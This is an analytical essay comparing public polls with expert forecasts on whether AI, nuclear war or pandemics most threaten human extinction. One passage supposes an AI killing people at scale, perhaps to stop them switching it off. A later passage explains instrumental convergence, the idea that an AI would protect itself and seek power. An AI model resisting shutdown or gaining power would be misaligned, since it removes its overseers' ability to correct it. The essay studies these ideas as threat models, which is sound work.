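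The evidence is better for another explanation, trust in government. People may worry less about a dangerous technology when they trust the government that oversees it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that Democrats and independents doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use, while Republicans are divided. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The timing also fits, because a Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026. However, conservatives did not become less worried after Donald Trump returned to office, though this explanation implies they should have. AI's progress may have cancelled out the reassurance, but no poll has tested this.

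British evidence suggests that ideology also matters apart from who is in power. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views viewed the benefits of a range of AI applications more favourably. The study was published a year after the Labour Party took office, so trust in a government of their own side is unlikely to explain these people's views. However, the study covered uses of AI rather than extinction.

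The backlash against AI has also spread among conservatives. Between the Annenberg centre's two surveys of 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Republicans seem to have turned against data centres about as quickly as Democrats did, without becoming more afraid of extinction.

### A smaller gap between voters

Politico's September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 adults found a smaller divide. According to Landymore, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that it could were evenly split between the two groups.

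This 10-point gap is compatible with YouGov's 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives. Many Harris voters are moderates, so comparing voters understates the contrast between liberals and conservatives. The questions also differed, and a Trump voter can accept that AI might destroy humanity without being concerned about it. When YouGov asked that month how serious AI's risks were, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who answered "very serious" differed by 24 points.

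In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported a pause in AI development, while 28% and 40%, respectively, wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Party seems to affect how seriously Americans take the danger, and what they want done about it, more than whether they believe it exists.

A regression by Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes tools for better reasoning, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. The full model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. But conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, and because the overall score combined 16 separate concerns, it could also hide a party gap on extinction.

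### Young people and extinction

Younger Americans are more afraid of extinction from AI than older ones. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about it, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the August 2025 ranking, the youngest group was again about twice as likely to pick AI (21% against 11%).

The gap mostly reflects young adults' greater concern about extinction in general, rather than about AI in particular. In 2023, they were about twice as likely to be concerned about humanity ending for any reason (62% against 29%), and the age gaps for climate change, asteroids and an alien invasion were about as large as the gap for AI. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group.

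In that poll, about two-thirds of every age group were concerned about nuclear weapons. Young adults were almost as concerned about AI, while people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons as about AI. Yet when YouGov made people choose in 2025, 61% of under-30s picked nuclear war, almost three times the share who picked AI. Young adults may fear AI nearly as often as nuclear war but still think nuclear war is more likely to wipe out humanity.

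On AI in daily life, the age pattern was the reverse. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 42% of those under 30. Which generation appeared more afraid of AI that year therefore depended on the question. By June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited had risen to 55% among under-30s, close to the 59% among people aged 65 and over. The share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

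In 2025, 31% of older people picked a pandemic, compared with 20% of younger people. The difference is only just larger than chance would explain, but it matches the clearer pattern in Britain in 2022.

### Men and women

In the same 2025 poll, similar shares of men and women picked AI (16% and 17%) and a pandemic (24% and 27%). The only large gap was for the asteroid, which 27% of men and 17% of women chose.

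Women are more pessimistic about AI in other respects. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 50% of women and 40% of men expected it to have a negative effect on society, and 27% of women and 19% of men said advances in AI scared them. Being a woman also weakly predicted concern in Clearer Thinking's regression, where the only other noticeable predictor was spirituality.

### Whether using AI makes people less afraid

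People who use AI more tend to be less negative about it. The Annenberg centre grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month and asked what impact they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years.

| Expected a negative impact | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had not used AI in the past month | 46% | 54% |
| Once, twice or a few times | 47% | 40% |
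| Many times or almost every day | 34% | 29% |
| Everyone | 42% | 39% |

Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. The change between the two surveys may support the second explanation. Nearly all the respondents in the second survey had also taken part in the first, but the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If people who had come to dislike AI stopped using it, non-users as a group would have become more pessimistic and users more optimistic, even if nobody's opinion changed between the surveys. The centre could check this by tracking individuals who started or stopped using AI, but it has published only group totals.

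Other traits could also explain why heavy users are more positive about AI. In June 2025, YouGov found that men were more likely than women to use AI for many purposes, including help with coding (19% against 7%), and men are less negative about AI to begin with. Age works in the opposite direction. In the Annenberg survey, people under 30 used AI more than people aged 65 and over but were more likely to expect harm from it (47% against 30% in the summer). Age therefore can't explain the difference and may hide part of it.

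In April 2023, frequent AI users were much more concerned than people who had never used AI that it would end humanity. The non-users were also less concerned about some of the other threats, so the difference may have come from the kind of people who tried AI early. A late 2024 survey, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found that 36% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Age may explain that gap too, since in YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over.

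Users in 2026 are also a different group from users in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. The newer users may mainly want help with tasks such as writing email, and may never have read an argument about extinction. Having worked in the industry also makes little difference. In early 2026, YouGov found that 43% of Americans who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

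### Religion and the end of the world

Many people already have a view about how the world will end before a pollster mentions nuclear war or AI. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, 2026) examines these views. The researchers developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, publicly registered their plan of analysis, and then surveyed 1,409 American adults. This main sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

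The questionnaire measures how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a divine or supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. Nearly a third of the main sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. Far fewer Britons, at most 11%, told YouGov that an extinction event was likely in their lifetime.

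The wording probably explains much of this difference. Billet told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people take "the end of the world" to mean extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilization or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. The researchers also recruited people from particular religious groups, so the one-third figure is a less reliable estimate for the whole country.

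Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random, and rated how severe it was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support such measures. People who expected humans to cause the end also saw greater risk. Those who expected God or another supernatural force to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures.

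These patterns held after the researchers accounted for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. But they are correlations, and being frightened by news of war might lead someone to believe the end is near, rather than the belief causing the fear. The study also used broad categories, grouping nuclear war with the collapse of states, pandemics with the erosion of social cohesion, and AI with disinformation. It is therefore better evidence about how people respond to global threats in general than about which of the three they fear most.

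Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to expect the end of the world to have a divine cause and to see it as a step towards something better. People who viewed the end positively were more tolerant of risk but also more supportive of extreme measures, a combination the researchers found puzzling. A person with these beliefs might think nuclear war is coming and still see little point in trying to prevent it.

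Earlier experiments also produced mixed results. In two studies reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues found that firm believers in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity. In three more, thinking about symbolic immortality (living on through something that outlasts the individual) made believers more resistant to scientific evidence for such a prediction.

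In interviews in Malawi's cities, some Christians described the Covid-19 pandemic as a biblical sign of Christ's return, and *Religion, politics and COVID-19 risk perception among urban residents in Malawi* links this belief to a lower sense of risk. That resembles the American finding about divine causes, though interviews can't show how common the belief was. When the pandemic broke out in Spain, people disagreed more strongly that the world was about to end, and they agreed more once restrictions eased, according to *Polarization of beliefs as a consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

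### Differences between countries

Britons and Americans give similar answers to YouGov's extinction question. The British shares for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI in 2023 were all within four points of the American shares in August 2025. But the two countries have much in common, including a language and many of the same films and news stories, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people think elsewhere.

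The Munich Security Conference's yearly survey covers all three risks and includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa as well as the G7. After 2021, concern about a future pandemic fell much less in those four countries than in the G7, while the use of nuclear weapons fell slightly in their ranking but not in the G7's. Respondents rank risks to their own country, so a Brazilian who thinks nuclear war could end civilization could still rank it low because Brazil is an unlikely target.

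Expectations of a world war differ even among close allies. In early 2026, Germans were only about half as likely as Americans or Britons to expect one within five years. Germany is the closest of the three to the fighting in Ukraine, so a country's distance from a war does not predict how many of its people expect a larger one.

The World Risk Poll covers far more countries, 140 in its latest round, but asks an open question about the greatest risk to people's own safety. Americans most often named road accidents and crime. One in ten named politics, compared with a global average of 1%, according to a Gallup summary quoted in beSpacific's *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety*. Politics was named by 9% in Hungary and 5% in countries including Russia, Myanmar and Israel. People asked about their own safety apparently think first of everyday dangers, so the poll can't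 show whether people in Hungary or Myanmar fear AI more than nuclear war.

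## Where the public and the specialists disagree

People polled in Britain and the United States rank nuclear war first among the likely causes of human extinction, well ahead of AI. Many specialists in extinction risk would reverse that order. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He offered these as rough orders of magnitude, but rounding cannot explain a hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war. A 2008 survey of experts by Sandberg and Bostrom found the same order, with estimated chances of extinction by 2100 of 5% from AI, about 2% from disease and 1% from nuclear war.

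### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read each other's arguments, debated and revised their forecasts.

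The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

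| Median chance by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Each row of the specialists' figures comes from a different group (13 specialists in nuclear weapons, seven in biology and about 30 in AI), so no single person gave that ranking. If people tend to overrate the danger they work on, all three rows could be too high. The biology row is the least reliable. The institute feared that debating engineered pathogens would give people dangerous ideas, so it asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 14 biology specialists, eight of them graduate students, answered the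 first survey, and seven answered the second. The experts as a single group thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

AI ranks first in both columns for extinction, which is the clearest difference from the polls. But the two groups of forecasters also disagreed widely with each other, and four months of debate barely changed either group's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome will prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

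### Why a nuclear war would leave survivors

Nuclear war ranks low as a cause of extinction mainly because killing billions of people is far easier than killing everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the tournament pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Famine could reach many places that the bombs did not. Yet even modellers who expect a severe nuclear winter put deaths from a war between the United States and Russia at more than 5 billion, which would leave almost 3 billion people alive.

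The survivors of such a nuclear war might never rebuild, and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse even if nobody else dies. His 1 in 1,000 estimate therefore implies that he considers such a war unlikely, recovery likely, or both.

The models of nuclear winter are a more serious difficulty because nobody has been able to test them. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could kill a tenth of humanity through its effect on the climate, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. One team noted that most research on the subject seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether the campaigning had shaped the models or resulted from them. This dispute may explain why the nuclear specialists' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but seven times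 theirs for extinction.

The argument that some people would survive is weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a pathogen spreads by itself and could infect people long before they fell ill. To cause extinction, though, it would still have to reach every remote island. Many superforecasters also doubted that anyone would want such a weapon, since it can't be aimed and a state that wants to kill people has easier ways to do it. They put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at about a seventh of the risk from nuclear war, whereas Ord puts it at 33 times the nuclear risk. Some careful forecasters therefore disagree with the specialists who warn that the public neglects engineered pandemics.

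Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, suggests that participants may have rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt down any survivors. Hadshar, who summarised the teams' arguments with the institute, lists several ways an AI might kill on that scale, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. It might do so to stop people from switching it off. Sceptics replied that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That objection is good if the AI has to find people one by one, but less convincing if it alters the whole environment for its own purposes, for example by cooling the planet, because it could then kill people as a side effect.

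### Mass death or extinction, and by when

The superforecasters agree with the public that nuclear war is the greatest of the three dangers when the question is about mass death. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The polls and the forecasts therefore disagree partly because people have different outcomes in mind.

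The institute also put the nuclear questions to 478 members of the public, most of them college graduates. Their median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 10%, close to the specialists' 8%. Their median estimate for extinction was 2%, almost four times the specialists' figure. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how often it expects a nuclear catastrophe to cause human extinction. The result is 1 in 5 for the public, about 1 in 15 for the nuclear specialists and about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters. The exact values mean little, because these are ratios of medians and members of the public give very different probabilities when the format changes. But the public and the specialists seem to differ less over whether a nuclear catastrophe will happen than over whether anyone would survive it.

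The deadline matters to forecasters too, as it does to the public, and YouGov's extinction question doesn't give one.

| Median chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons (specialists) | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI (specialists) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

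In 2022 both the superforecasters and the specialists thought nuclear weapons much more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even for extinction by 2030, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead, while the specialists put both risks at 0.02%. Someone who chose nuclear war in a poll that year, with the near future in mind, agreed with most of the forecasters. But the definition and the deadline don't fully explain the disagreement. The AI specialists' estimate of mass death by 2050 is already higher than the nuclear specialists', and the public didn't put AI first in any poll described so far.

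These numbers rest on little data, because the decades without a nuclear war rule out only fairly high yearly risks. Some participants used the rule of three, which estimates the likely upper limit on the yearly probability as 3 divided by the number of years without the event. For the 77 years since 1945, that is about 3.9% a year. The superforecasters' 4% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.05% a year, roughly 75 times lower. An estimate that far below the limit depends on judgement, including about how close the Cold War's false alarms and crises came to war.

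### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Specialists separate extinction from mass death partly because many of them think extinction is far worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills almost everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

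*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether ordinary people agree with specialists. It surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. They compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome and thought it should be prevented. But most also thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Only about a quarter of the British public sample thought the second step was worse when they saw the plain version of the question.

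That answer makes sense if people are comparing death tolls. In a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. More people considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers described a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, which removed some of this difference. The share also rose to about half when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when survival would lead to a very good future. People seem to care about the long term when they think of it, but they usually focus on the immediate deaths.

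If so, many poll respondents may treat "most likely to cause human extinction" as a question about the worst disaster they can imagine. To them, a war that kills 80% of humanity is already close to the worst case, so they have little reason to consider whether a few million people would survive, which is the deciding question for Ord.

### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other tests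 of AI, the average probability given to the actual outcome was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among specialists.

This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' lowest numbers for AI, particularly those for 2030. It is weaker evidence about the danger, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The two groups remained far apart even under this shared assumption. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%.

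In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The gap between these two well-informed groups is larger than any between the public and the experts in the tournament.

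Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The specialists overestimated progress in clean energy more than the superforecasters did. Forecasters' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various risks, so the results can't yet show whose estimates for 2100 deserve more weight.

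### Voters and AI researchers

The people who study AI's dangers are a small part of the field, and AI researchers in general are more optimistic than the public. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and over 1,000 published AI researchers in 2024. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that the researchers were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects, especially on medical care, the economy and education. Similarly, in the 1970s, professional risk assessors considered nuclear power much safer than lay people did.

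In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from AI, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilization. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they wanted AI development to go more slowly. Compared with the experts, voters saw the misuse of AI, for example by terrorists, as especially threatening.

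The two groups still largely agreed on which harms were likely and which were severe. Both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would be much worse if they happened. Voters, though, considered existential risks more likely than the experts did. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Only 120 (1.5%) of the 8,000 experts the researchers contacted took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Because all 18 harms involved AI, the study doesn't show whether either group fears AI more than nuclear war.

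For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. The survey asked them to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 answered. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. The team concluded that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. Just 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in surveys from 2023, but both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime from a list of possible harms.

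The 3% measures only researchers' main worry, so it is weak evidence of how many think AI could end humanity. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of a flood of misinformation could sensibly name misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" separately, and another 4% named it, although loss of control is the route to extinction that researchers discuss most.

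Direct questions about extinction produce much more alarming results. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions reflected the outlook of people who already expected disaster. If many sceptics did the same, the median would be too high.

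AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly convincing reply. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced the result by themselves. AI Impacts adds that 15% of the researchers it contacted responded, compared with about 4% for the University College London survey. (O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the share who started their survey, including those whose answers they didn't use.)

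The reply doesn't show that researchers really believe the chance is 5%. The public's estimates of extinction from AI fell sharply when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, and nobody seems to have tried this on AI researchers. One of the institute's employees, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts because most of them had already thought their views through. That is plausible for people who study AI risk, but less so for a computer-vision researcher who has hardly thought about it.

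### Whom to trust

The best reason to trust the specialists is that they know how each disaster would unfold. Someone who has read the research on soot and harvests has a better basis for judging whether a nuclear war would leave survivors than someone who remembers a film. The institute's public sample also did much worse on the 38 questions, with an average accuracy that would have put them around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. The people sampled were educated, so the wider public might have done worse still.

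But people who think extinction from AI is absurd seldom spend a career studying it, so a survey of those who do will show more concern than the evidence alone might justify. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider existential risk a priority. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

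Selection probably has the opposite effect among people who build AI. Few would join the field if they expected AI to kill everyone, and many have jobs or shares that depend on its success. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the experts in their study were too complacent or the voters too alarmed.

People who work in AI don't always know the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gain power, since both would help it reach the goal. The least worried people were the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but worry could also lead to familiarity, since people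 who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Even so, 77% of those surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Specialists can be inconsistent too. The biology specialists in the tournament put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens 100 times as high as the superforecasters did, yet they expected fewer biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen, or that they were considering other routes to extinction, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

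Members of the public have no professional stake in the answer, since they don't risk a research grant or share options by telling YouGov that AI is harmless or deadly. But their answers are not independent if most of them have seen the same headlines, and their agreement that nuclear war could end humanity is not evidence about how long soot stays in the stratosphere. Specialists deserve more trust on that sort of question. On AI, the specialists in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction, while the worried specialists in the later project put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, so anyone who defers to specialists has to choose which ones to trust.

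Governments also can't set priorities from probabilities alone. When the institute asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. After the tournament, the institute asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons. They apparently thought AI was receiving too little money for its level of risk, which is compatible with the public's belief that nuclear war is the greater danger.
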